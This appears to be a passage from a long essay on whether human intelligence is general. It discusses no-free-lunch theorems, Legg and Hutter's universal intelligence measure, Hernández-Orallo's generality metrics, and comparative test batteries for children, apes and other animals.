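Chollet, like Goldfeder and colleagues, thinks people can learn a wide range of things but that a great many tasks are still beyond them. But Chollet thinks human learning extends well beyond the tasks that guided human evolution, while Goldfeder and colleagues think people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Chollet calls human intelligence general in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction in terms. In ordinary usage it isn't one, since a general hospital is called general because it treats many kinds of illness, even though it can't cure all of them. Yampolskiy, despite his strict definition, also allows that humans and other animals have what he calls limited domain generality.

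The best evidence for this limited generality is that people learn things evolution could not have prepared them for. Huge numbers of teenagers learn calculus, which is less than four hundred years old and so too recent for natural selection to have adapted anyone to it. Defenders of the range argument can reply that people invented calculus and chess, and that an invention spreads only if others can learn it. Chess has a flat board and visible pieces, and would have attracted few players if it had a four-dimensional board and invisible ones. Culture may therefore select tasks that humans can do, much as test makers do.

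This reply explains why the tasks people pass on are ones that people can learn, but not why there are so many or why they are so unlike anything our ancestors did. Someone who searched all day for new things a pocket calculator can do would find only arithmetic. Some problems also arise in nature regardless of human ability, such as predicting eclipses or getting rid of smallpox. People have solved some of these after centuries of failure and have not solved others.

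### A battery not chosen for human success

To find out how broad human ability is, researchers would need a test battery that was not designed around human abilities. They would have to fix a rule for producing tasks before anyone tried them, draw tasks at random, and keep every task with a checkable answer, even those everyone fails. Suppose the rule produces 200 tasks. Nobody can ever learn 150 of them, everyone masters 20, and mastery of the other 30 varies from person to person. An ordinary test maker would keep only those 30, and people would look reasonably capable. The full battery would show that each person can master between 20 and 50 of the 200 tasks.

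The scoring would have to change as well, because ranking people against one another hides how well they do as a group. Each task needs a fixed standard, such as the best possible route or the score of a player who moves at random. The researchers should also give people time to practise and record how fast they improve, so that a poor first attempt isn't mistaken for an inability to learn. Like Dubey and colleagues, they could present the same task with and without familiar cues. Animals and machines should take the battery too. If a machine succeeds where every person fails, the task is possible and people have a blind spot, whereas a task that no person, animal or machine can solve may have no solution.

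Chollet argues that any measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that for now the tasks that matter to humans are the only range we can meaningfully study. His own benchmark, ARC, assumes only knowledge close to what people are born with. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance as the standard and would measure how fast a system learns useful tasks, whether or not people can do them. But they leave open what "useful" means, and suggest that it could depend on economic value or on what society agrees on. Either way, people would still be choosing the tasks, but for their value to humans rather than for whether humans can do them.

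Somebody also has to choose the rule for producing tasks. A rule that produces video games might make people look far more capable than one that produces problems in scrambled vision. Researchers could use several rules and report the results for each, so readers can see how much the results depend on the rule.

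## Generality over all possible problems

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people who think they are general are under "an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length. LeCun's main example was again chess, which he said people play badly because they don't have enough memory to search the possible moves. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

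Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that, with enough time, memory and data, a general system can in theory learn anything computable, meaning anything a computer program could work out. He called human brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's simplified mathematical model of a computer.

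Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in writing in February 2026. They denied confusing the two ideas and said that humans neither have universal intelligence nor can learn everything computable. They doubted that brains are approximate Turing machines, and argued that even if brains are, a person has finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

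Both sides rely on mathematical results about all possible problems. These results are sound, but they show less about humans than either side suggests.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a learner has to discover a hidden rule that gives a yes or a no for every string of three bits. There are eight strings, from 000 to 111, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The learner has seen the answers for six strings. The answer was no for the four that begin with 0, and yes for 100 and 101. Most people would now guess that the answer is yes whenever the string begins with 1. But four different rules fit what the learner has seen, one for each way of answering 110 and 111. Here is how many of those last two answers three different learners would get right:

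| True answers for 110 and 111 | Guesses yes, yes | Guesses no, no | Guesses yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over all possible yes/no problems of any given size, every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right, so a sensible learner does no better than one who bets against the obvious pattern. David Wolpert proved this in 1996. In 1997 he and William Macready published similar theorems for optimisation, where a program searches for the best solution to a problem. People call these results the no-free-lunch theorems because a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

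Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to reject any definition of AI that requires true generality. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument would be decisive if learning one task never helped with another, but they acknowledge that it can when the tasks share a structure. Someone who has learned to read, for example, doesn't have to start again with each new book.

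The averages in the table are equal only because each of the four rules counts equally. If the rule "yes if the string begins with 1" had a 70% chance of being true and the other three had 10% each, the learner who guesses yes twice would get 1.6 answers right on average, and the learner who guesses no twice would get 0.4.

So it matters whether the problems we meet are spread evenly over all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they are far from evenly spread. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Nearly all possible strings of bits have no program much shorter than themselves. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string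 itself, and at most one in about half a million has a program twenty or more bits shorter. An average over all possible rules is therefore almost entirely an average over rules with no pattern to find.

Real data sets do have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the correct answers for labelled pictures and for tables of data from various fields, and could usually store them in far less space than random answers would need. They also arranged the numbers in tables, such as records of airline delays, as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still learned to predict the answers, so some of the structure that helps with pictures is also present in unrelated data.

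Tides and seasons repeat whether or not anybody records them. But people rarely collect data in which they expect no pattern, so the tasks they choose may exaggerate how orderly the world is. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a learner that does well across a very wide range of problems in a world like this one, but they do imply that it needs assumptions that suit the world. People in the video game experiments needed such assumptions too.

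LeCun has also argued by counting that humans are ridiculously specialised. His example is a million nerve fibres from the eye, each of which is either on or off. The number of possible patterns is 2 to the power of a million, which has about 300,000 digits. A yes/no rule gives an answer for every pattern, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of the number of patterns. The brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules.

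The arithmetic is right, but any computer would fail in the same way. A machine with 10⁸⁰ bits of memory, roughly one for every atom in the visible universe, could represent at most 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ different rules, still a vanishingly small fraction of the total. Counting the rules can't show that humans are more specialised than other possible thinkers, because by this measure all finite thinkers are about equally specialised.

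### Why Turing universality is too weak

A machine is Turing universal if it can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. Some extremely simple systems meet this standard. One of them, Rule 110, is a row of black and white cells that all update together in steps. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay the same. This is one of only 256 possible rules that set a cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row.

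Nobody would call Rule 110 intelligent. It could run a program that learns, but somebody would have to write that program and encode it in the row of cells. Universality concerns what a system can do when given instructions, whereas Hassabis was talking about what a brain can learn. A system can be universal without being able to learn by itself. With unlimited memory, a programmable calculator would be universal and an ordinary one would not, but neither would learn without being programmed to.

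People do meet the standard in one sense. Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and anyone with enough paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand. But at one step per second, a person would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a second or so. LeCun and his co-authors are right that such limits matter. If we ignore them, people, phones and rows of coloured cells all count as equally general. Universality has the advantage of not depending on anyone's choice of tasks, but it does so by ignoring how well or how fast a system does anything.

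### Why success on every problem is too strong

At the other extreme, one could require a general intelligence to succeed at everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game that shows why this requirement is too strict. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time. But in round 13, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

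No amount of intelligence would help here, because nothing in the first twelve rounds gives a warning. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an even simpler case, in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it receives the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it receives nothing forever. A mirror-image environment swaps the two choices. The agent has to choose before it has any information, so whatever it does, it will fail in one of the two environments.

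A weaker requirement is that an agent eventually does about as well as possible, on average over time, in every computable environment. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore designed an agent that achieves this. The result doesn't depend on how anyone weights the environments, so it doesn't rely on a human choice of tasks. But this requirement doesn't describe intelligence well. As Leike and Hutter point out, such an agent has to keep exploring even when it knows that an action is very likely to be dangerous. It can also meet the requirement by falling into a trap it can't escape, because once it is there, no other action would do better.

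### Legg and Hutter's measure

A usable measure therefore has to give partial credit and to count some problems more than others. The best-known attempt comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and others, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

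*Υ*(*π*) = the sum of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*) over all environments *μ*

The agent, *π*, is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment, *μ*, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1.

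*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. If the shortest program has ten bits, the weight is 1/1,024, and if it has twenty, about one in a million. The result, *Υ*(*π*), is the agent's universal intelligence.

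Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence. If an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four positions, and then 58. We reject 58 because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated, and an agent that also prefers simpler rules will do well under Legg and Hutter's weighting.

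The weighting also avoids the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that every problem counts equally. Very complicated environments are the great majority, but together they contribute little to the total, so an agent could fail in nearly all of them and still get a high universal intelligence score.

Suppose that two simple games have descriptions of five and six bits and that chess has a description of thirty bits (the real figure would be much larger). A program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else scores about one billionth. A crude learner that gets 60% of the reward in the two simple games and nothing in chess scores 0.6 × (1/32 + 1/64), or about 0.03. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward in the past.

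Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. They expect a person to do well in very simple environments, but they consider the brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes information from the senses. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs. This is closer to LeCun's view than to Hassabis's, but they present it as a guess that experiments would need to test.

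Such experiments can only be approximate, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of everything. Legg and Hutter therefore call their formula a definition rather than a test.

### The choice of a reference machine

Although the formula is mathematical, it still depends on one human choice. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and somebody has to choose that language, which computer scientists call the reference machine. A language with a built-in command for playing chess would make chess one of the simplest environments.

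For many purposes, the choice of language hardly matters. Anything written in one language can also be written in another by adding a program that translates the first into the second, so changing the language changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is negligible for a file of a million bits, but in Legg and Hutter's formula each bit halves or doubles a weight, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

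Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people stuck to simple machines. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that without some such restriction the ranking can be almost anything, which is the most serious problem with Legg and Hutter's measure.

The proof uses the environment with heaven and hell. We can choose a reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first action happens to be the right one and below 0.001 otherwise, and nothing it learns later makes much difference.

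Leike and Hutter used the same idea to show that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which that behaviour gets close to the highest possible score. They built an environment that gives an agent no further reward once it departs from the chosen behaviour, and picked a machine that gives this environment a very large weight. They also proved that AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed to get the maximum score on a given machine, can get close to the lowest possible score if the machine changes but the agent doesn't.

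It is hard to exclude these machines on the grounds that they are rigged and nobody would choose them in good faith. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can imitate one another, and found that this method gives no answer. We might allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. Short translators don't always prevent rigging, either. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Ten extra bits are enough for that rigged machine to imitate the ordinary one.

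These proofs concern what a malicious or unlucky choice of machine could do. They don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person ranks as more general than a chess computer, and Legg and Hutter found that the order of their simple agents wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. The measure can probably support comparisons as lopsided as a person against a chess computer, as almost any weighting of tasks can. But until someone can say which machine is the right one, it can't support LeCun's claim that humans are highly specialised compared with everything that could exist, or the opposite claim.

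### Giving one test to people and machines

Some researchers have tried to turn these ideas into practical tests. Around the turn of the century, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo wrote the C-test, which consists of letter series much like those in IQ tests, except that a formula determines how hard each one should be. The formula measures a series' complexity by combining the length of a program that produces the series with the time the program takes to run, which makes the complexity possible to calculate. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g, has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves a series that moves forwards two letters at a time with one that moves backwards.

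The C-test removes one human choice, since its author didn't need to try the items on people to find out which were hard. But he still chose to use letters and decided which kinds of pattern to include. Using letters gives people who know the alphabet an advantage unrelated to computation.

Giving the same problem to very different subjects is harder still. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) propose keeping the task the same and adapting the interface, so that a person might see shapes on a screen while a program receives numbers. They consider an interface fair only if it gives away none of the solution and hides none of the problem. They also note that an interface can preserve all the information and still make the task much harder. LeCun's scrambled optic nerve would be an example.

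Their solution is to try many interfaces and speeds and count the subject's best result. This is fair to the subject, but nobody can try every interface. When a subject fails, we may not know whether it was unable to do the task or the testers gave up too soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention patients whom doctors believed unconscious until someone noticed they could answer by blinking or, in one case, by imagining things inside a brain scanner.

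In an early trial, people and simple learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces, and people didn't clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this to mean that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They had good reasons, since it contained only simple patterns and no social situations, and didn't adapt to the subject's level. But Lewis Terman reasoned similarly when he blamed teachers for ratings that disagreed with his scale. If researchers reject a test because humans don't score higher than programs, they are using a human standard again, even though the tasks came from a formula.

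### Separating capability from generality

A system can get a middling score because it does all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, or because it is excellent at half of the topics and hopeless at the rest. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They give each task a difficulty and plot the share of tasks that a person, animal or machine gets right at each level. For most test-takers, this share falls as difficulty rises.

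Capability is the area under this curve. Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a cliff, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure on everything above it. To measure this, they calculate what they call the spread:

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the tasks passed − capability))

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One program passes every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5, and the average difficulty of the tasks it passes is 2.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is as high as it can be. Another program passes half the tasks at every level. It might, for example, solve all the number problems and none of the word problems. Its capability is also 5, but the average difficulty of the tasks it passes is 5, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. A third program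 fails every task below difficulty 5 and passes every task above it. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is about 7.

To compare tests with different scales, they convert generality to a number between −1 and 1. The first program gets 1, the second gets 0 because difficulty doesn't affect its results, and the third gets −1. Unlike *g*, this number doesn't depend on how other people do, so it can be calculated for a single individual. The identical clones, who have no *g*, could all have high generality.

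The researchers applied these measures to old and new data from people, animals and machines. When 496 people solved 23 mazes, their average generality was only 0.31, and about 13% had a generality below zero, meaning they tended to fail the easier mazes more than the harder ones. No single factor explained more than about an eighth of the variance in scores, but some individuals were very general by the new measure. On the letter series, 48 people had an average generality of 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series with such steps but missed easy series of any other kind.

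In another comparison, humans, macaques and six neural networks had to recognise distorted pictures of objects. Humans had the highest capability and generality. On the easiest pictures, accuracy was always above 60% for humans and macaques, but not for any of the networks. In a separate test, ten rats had to distinguish new smells from ones they had already encountered, with up to 72 smells to remember. Their generality was low because their results hardly depended on the number of smells.

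The researchers concluded that humans tend to be more general than other animals and than the AI systems of the time, although machines were more general than people on one set of computer-generated environments. Those AI systems were mostly narrow programs that are now far out of date, so we can infer little about current models from the comparison.

### Who decides what is difficult

These measures don't depend on a population of test takers, but they do depend on the difficulty scale. The researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by the size of their petals and sepals, scoring the same answers to the same flowers with two definitions of difficulty. In the first, a flower was difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. In the second, it was difficult if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. A neural network had the highest capability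 with the first definition, but a much simpler method called a linear discriminant had the highest with the second. The most general program also changed.

The choice of scale also makes the rats' result hard to interpret. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of smells, assuming that more smells are harder to remember. If a rat instead finds some smells harder to tell apart than others, its results may follow a consistent pattern and still look erratic on this scale. Low generality can therefore mean either that a subject is specialised or that the testers don't know what it finds hard.

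This problem could bias comparisons between people and machines, because a difficulty scale designed around one can make the other's abilities look uneven. On a scale based on what people find difficult, recognising a cat is easy and multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard, so a calculator that can do only the multiplication looks extremely uneven. If the scale is based on the number of steps in a computation, multiplication is the easy task and the person looks uneven. This matters less to Chollet, who thinks a measure of intelligence needs a human frame of reference anyway, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to do without one.

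In 2025 Hernández-Orallo and different colleagues replaced the single measure of difficulty with eighteen separate scales for AI tests. Each scale rates how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, so a question can be hard because it needs long reasoning or because it needs obscure facts. The ratings follow written criteria, so other researchers can see why a question got its rating and can dispute the criteria. But people wrote those criteria and chose which eighteen demands to include.

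A comparison can still be convincing if its result holds when the scale changes. If humans fail fewer of the easy tasks than a machine does, both when "easy" means easy for people and when it means easy for machines, the result doesn't come from a scale that favours humans. The 2021 comparisons didn't apply this check to people.

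## Whether humans have a general capacity to learn

Chimpanzees don't smelt iron, sail ships or do calculus, so we can say that humans learn a wider range of things than chimpanzees without deciding how to weight every possible task. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rests his case for general intelligence on this comparison. LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a wiki entry on the forum he founded, sets out the argument. By general intelligence it means general learning capacity. Step by step, the argument runs:

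1. Humans are far better than chimpanzees at learning many unrelated fields, such as building ships, working metal and proving theorems.
2. Evolution did not prepare humans for each of these fields separately.
3. If the fields had no underlying mental work in common, there would be no reason for one species to be better at all of them at once.
4. The fields therefore share underlying mental work, and human brains do that work better.

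Skills that look unrelated may depend on the same mental abilities. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between steering a ship, hammering at an anvil and fighting with a spear. Someone who knows about the brain might notice that all three require people to correct a movement as they make it and to combine small actions into larger plans. If human brains do both of these better than chimpanzee brains, humans will be better at all three trades. LessWrong calls this example hugely oversimplified. It also says the human advantage may come from any number of new mental processes, improvements to old ones and brain size, so the conclusion doesn't require a single general mechanism.

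Yudkowsky's argument makes little use of *g*, because *g* describes how people differ from one another and the argument is about what people have and chimpanzees lack. Similarly, someone who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all. Looking for a general factor in pigeons' speed and turning would not help much, because every pigeon in the sample can already fly. LessWrong does count *g* as weak evidence, on the grounds that IQ probably wouldn't exist if general intelligence didn't. That may still give *g* too much weight, since the pocket calculators with dying batteries had a large general factor and couldn't learn anything.

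LessWrong calls human intelligence general in the sense that it is much more widely applicable than a chimpanzee's, and expects that a machine could be more general still. A mind can be general in this sense and still fail at tasks that a trivial program can do. For example, computers can turn a password into a scrambled string called a hash, and with a good method nobody knows a practical way to recover a long random password from its hash. A trivial program that happens to have the password stored can produce it at once. If one failure of this kind disqualified a mind, no mind that fits inside the physical universe would be general. This comparative definition avoids Yampolskiy's objection that one task beyond human learning is enough to show that humans aren't general, but it makes no claim about what share of possible tasks humans can learn.

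The third premise is the weak one. Two of LessWrong's examples, landing probes on Mars and proving Fermat's Last Theorem, depend on writing and mathematics, so a species without those would fail at both. A single specialised advantage, such as language, could let a species succeed in many fields. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in their hands, the length of their childhood and the size of their groups, and a comparison of two species can't separate these causes.

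LessWrong adds that people tend to underestimate how much different tasks have in common, because the differences are on the surface and the mental work is hidden. People can also overestimate it. As the same entry acknowledges, some serious people predicted that a computer would need general intelligence to play Go better than any human, but a specialised program did so without it.

### Many specialised mechanisms

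The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby developed the best-known alternative to the idea that humans have a general capacity to learn. They argue that the mind consists largely of mechanisms that each evolved to solve a problem our ancestors met repeatedly, such as recognising faces or catching people who cheat.

Cosmides and Tooby's most famous evidence comes from a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, but most people miss the 7. In another version with the same logic, the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, with a person's drink on one side and their age on the other. Most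 people correctly choose beer and 16. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people reason well about cheating because they have a mechanism for it, and that the mechanism doesn't help with other subjects. Dan Sperber and colleagues replied in 1995 that they could also make rules unrelated to cheating much easier to check by changing the wording and context.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) also reviews a theoretical case against a purely general mind. Such a mind would have to work out which of countless sights and sounds matter, choose among a rapidly growing number of possible actions, and do both in time. For example, an animal that had to learn from scratch that a moving shape in the sky can be a predator would probably die before it learned this.

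Burkart and colleagues think evolution could solve this problem by guiding what animals learn without fixing the content in advance. For example, young animals watch their mothers and handle the same objects. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't. A general ability to learn could therefore be useful as long as something directs it towards things worth learning.

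The strictest versions of the specialised account have trouble explaining reading. Around 1821, Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read any language, completed a writing system for Cherokee, and within a few years much of the nation could read and write. Their ancestors had no writing, so evolution can't have given them a mechanism for it. Defenders of specialised mechanisms can reply that readers use older mechanisms for vision and speech. That is very likely true, but a mechanism is general to the extent that people can use it for things it didn't evolve to do.

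A skill can also look like an evolved mechanism when it isn't one. People who learn to solve equations do it slowly at first and almost automatically later, so speed and lack of effort don't show that a skill is inborn. Burkart and colleagues call such learned skills secondary modules, and suggest identifying them by checking whether a skill varies between genetically similar groups. Some theorists use "module" very broadly. The philosopher Peter Carruthers considers most modules to be specialised learning systems and allows for central processes that control them. Under a definition this broad, almost the only remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky is over how many fields the same mechanisms are used in.

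### Accumulated culture

The other rival explanation is that the difference comes mainly from the knowledge people inherit from one another. A space probe is the work of thousands of people who relied on centuries of mathematics, so comparing it with what a chimpanzee can do exaggerates the difference between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee. Humans with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing, metal or wheels.

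The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses stories of lost explorers to illustrate how little people can work out for themselves. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper's Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They copied the Yandruwandha by eating a fern called nardoo, but they did not prepare it the same way, and unprepared nardoo is poisonous. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. General intelligence did not help Burke and Wills discover in a few months a preparation method that the Yandruwandha had worked out over many generations.

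Culture explains why people today can do so much more than people 50,000 years ago, but not why chimpanzees haven't accumulated anything comparable. Apes raised in human homes don't catch up with humans either. Several have learned to use a hundred or more signs or symbols, but none has learned algebra. Human children must therefore bring something to culture that apes lack. It could be a general ability to learn or a specialised talent for learning from other people.

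### One battery for children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the most direct attempt to decide between these two possibilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, children should do better than apes at everything by about the same margin. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from others, then at some age children should already be far better than apes at social tasks but no better at tasks involving objects.

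They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. None of them had seen the tasks before, and the full battery took three to five hours. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of a reward while the experimenter moved it around, pick the larger of two amounts, or infer from a noise where something was hidden. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution after a demonstration, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. These are the percentages of correct responses:

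| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural explanation and no support for the idea that humans simply have greater general intelligence.

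The tie between children and chimpanzees on causality depends on one of the four tasks, which gave each participant a single chance to pull in a reward with a stick. In that task, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children. Children beat chimpanzees at the other three tasks, and without the stick task the causality scores are 80% for children and 63% for chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's advantage on these three tasks and suggested that humans may instead be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be a more general ability than a talent for social learning.

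The size of the social gap also depends on the tasks. Learning by watching was tested in only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Guessing also raised scores in 90% of the physical tasks but in only a third of the social ones, and guessing shrinks the measured difference between groups. If one group knows the answer 80% of the time and another 40%, and both guess between two cups when they don't know, they will score 90% and 70%, which halves the gap.

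Apes might also do badly at social tasks because they are dealing with a human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks found no sign that this mattered, and that the children were shyer than the apes in a separate test of temperament. They also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees at physical tasks but better at social ones. Since people bred dogs to live with humans, this shows that a species can be good at social tasks without being generally intelligent.

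The larger problem is that the battery measured what children could do at one age, while a general capacity to learn concerns what they can go on to learn. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children who tied with them would be doing arithmetic a few years later. The study makes it unlikely that humans start life with a uniform advantage at every mental task, but it can't show whether their later advantage comes only from their talent for learning from others.

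### General factors in other species

Comparing more than two species is a better test of whether abilities go together. Burkart and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of experiment, in which a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings. Another analysis counted reports of innovation, tool use, deception and similar behaviour in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance and correlated with brain size. If primates had only separate mechanisms, each suited to its species' way of life, we would expect the rankings to change from task to task.

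These figures are large partly because the samples range from lemurs to great apes, and a more varied sample produces a larger general factor. The pattern is much weaker when researchers test individuals from several species on the same tasks. *A Modular Mind?* covered 99 individuals from seven primate species and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suspect that this is because individual scores are too noisy and the species were too similar.

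Within a species, the best evidence comes from mice. Researchers usually test them on learning mazes, telling smells apart and learning which signals predict a shock, and a general factor typically accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance in scores. One study of 43 mice took 21 other measurements and found that fear, general activity and sharper senses did not explain the factor. The results for chimpanzees conflict. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data on chimpanzees and children in 2010, they found two factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children and no general factor in either. A later study of 99 chimpanzees, using a shortened version of the battery, found a general factor, and found it again when 86 of them repeated the tests two years later. The 2010 analysis had sorted the tasks into groups in advance, while the later one used the data to determine how the tasks grouped.

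Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between mental abilities in animals. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. It is well below the typical correlation between human subtests.

This low average is consistent with the 30 to 40% in mice. If five tests all correlate at 0.185, the first component explains 35% of the variance, but it would explain 20% even if the tests were unrelated. In small samples, chance raises that baseline. In a study of 16 New Zealand robins given six tasks, the first component explained 34%, but with so few birds, unrelated scores would produce about a third on average. The percentage is therefore less informative than whether all the tasks load in the same direction.

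Poor measurement could also make the correlations look too low. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that researchers rarely know how reliable animal tests are, so low correlations could mean either separate abilities or imprecise tests. If the tests in the meta-analysis had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would double the average correlation to 0.37. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues compared animal tests meant to measure inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, and found no clear sign of a common ability. If tests of one supposed ability don't agree, it is hard to learn much from correlations between tests of different abilities.

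Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a general factor in pigeons, which they chose because pigeons, humans and other primates often do similar tasks. But a general factor in pigeons need not come from the same abilities as one in humans. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the proposal that animals solve many of these tests by learning simple associations, while humans are more likely to look for rules.

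### What animal batteries show about test design

These batteries help test the two arguments about test design because their makers had no human IQ scale to match. Herrmann and colleagues based their tasks on the problems primates face when they look for food and live in groups. Most of the tasks came from earlier experiments on single abilities, whose designers had no reason to care whether results on one task agreed with results on another. The results still correlate positively on average, which is hard to explain by designers choosing tasks that agree. The correlations are much weaker than in human batteries. This could be because such selection strengthens the human correlations, but noisy tests and differences between species could also explain the gap.

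The same battery supports part of the range argument. When researchers based the tasks on the lives of apes, young children no longer outperformed apes on all of them. Adults would surely have done better, but the result shows how much a species' apparent superiority can depend on which species the tasks are designed for. Even so, humans designed these tasks, and they left out abilities apes use in the wild, such as swinging through a forest canopy and remembering the locations of hundreds of fruiting trees.

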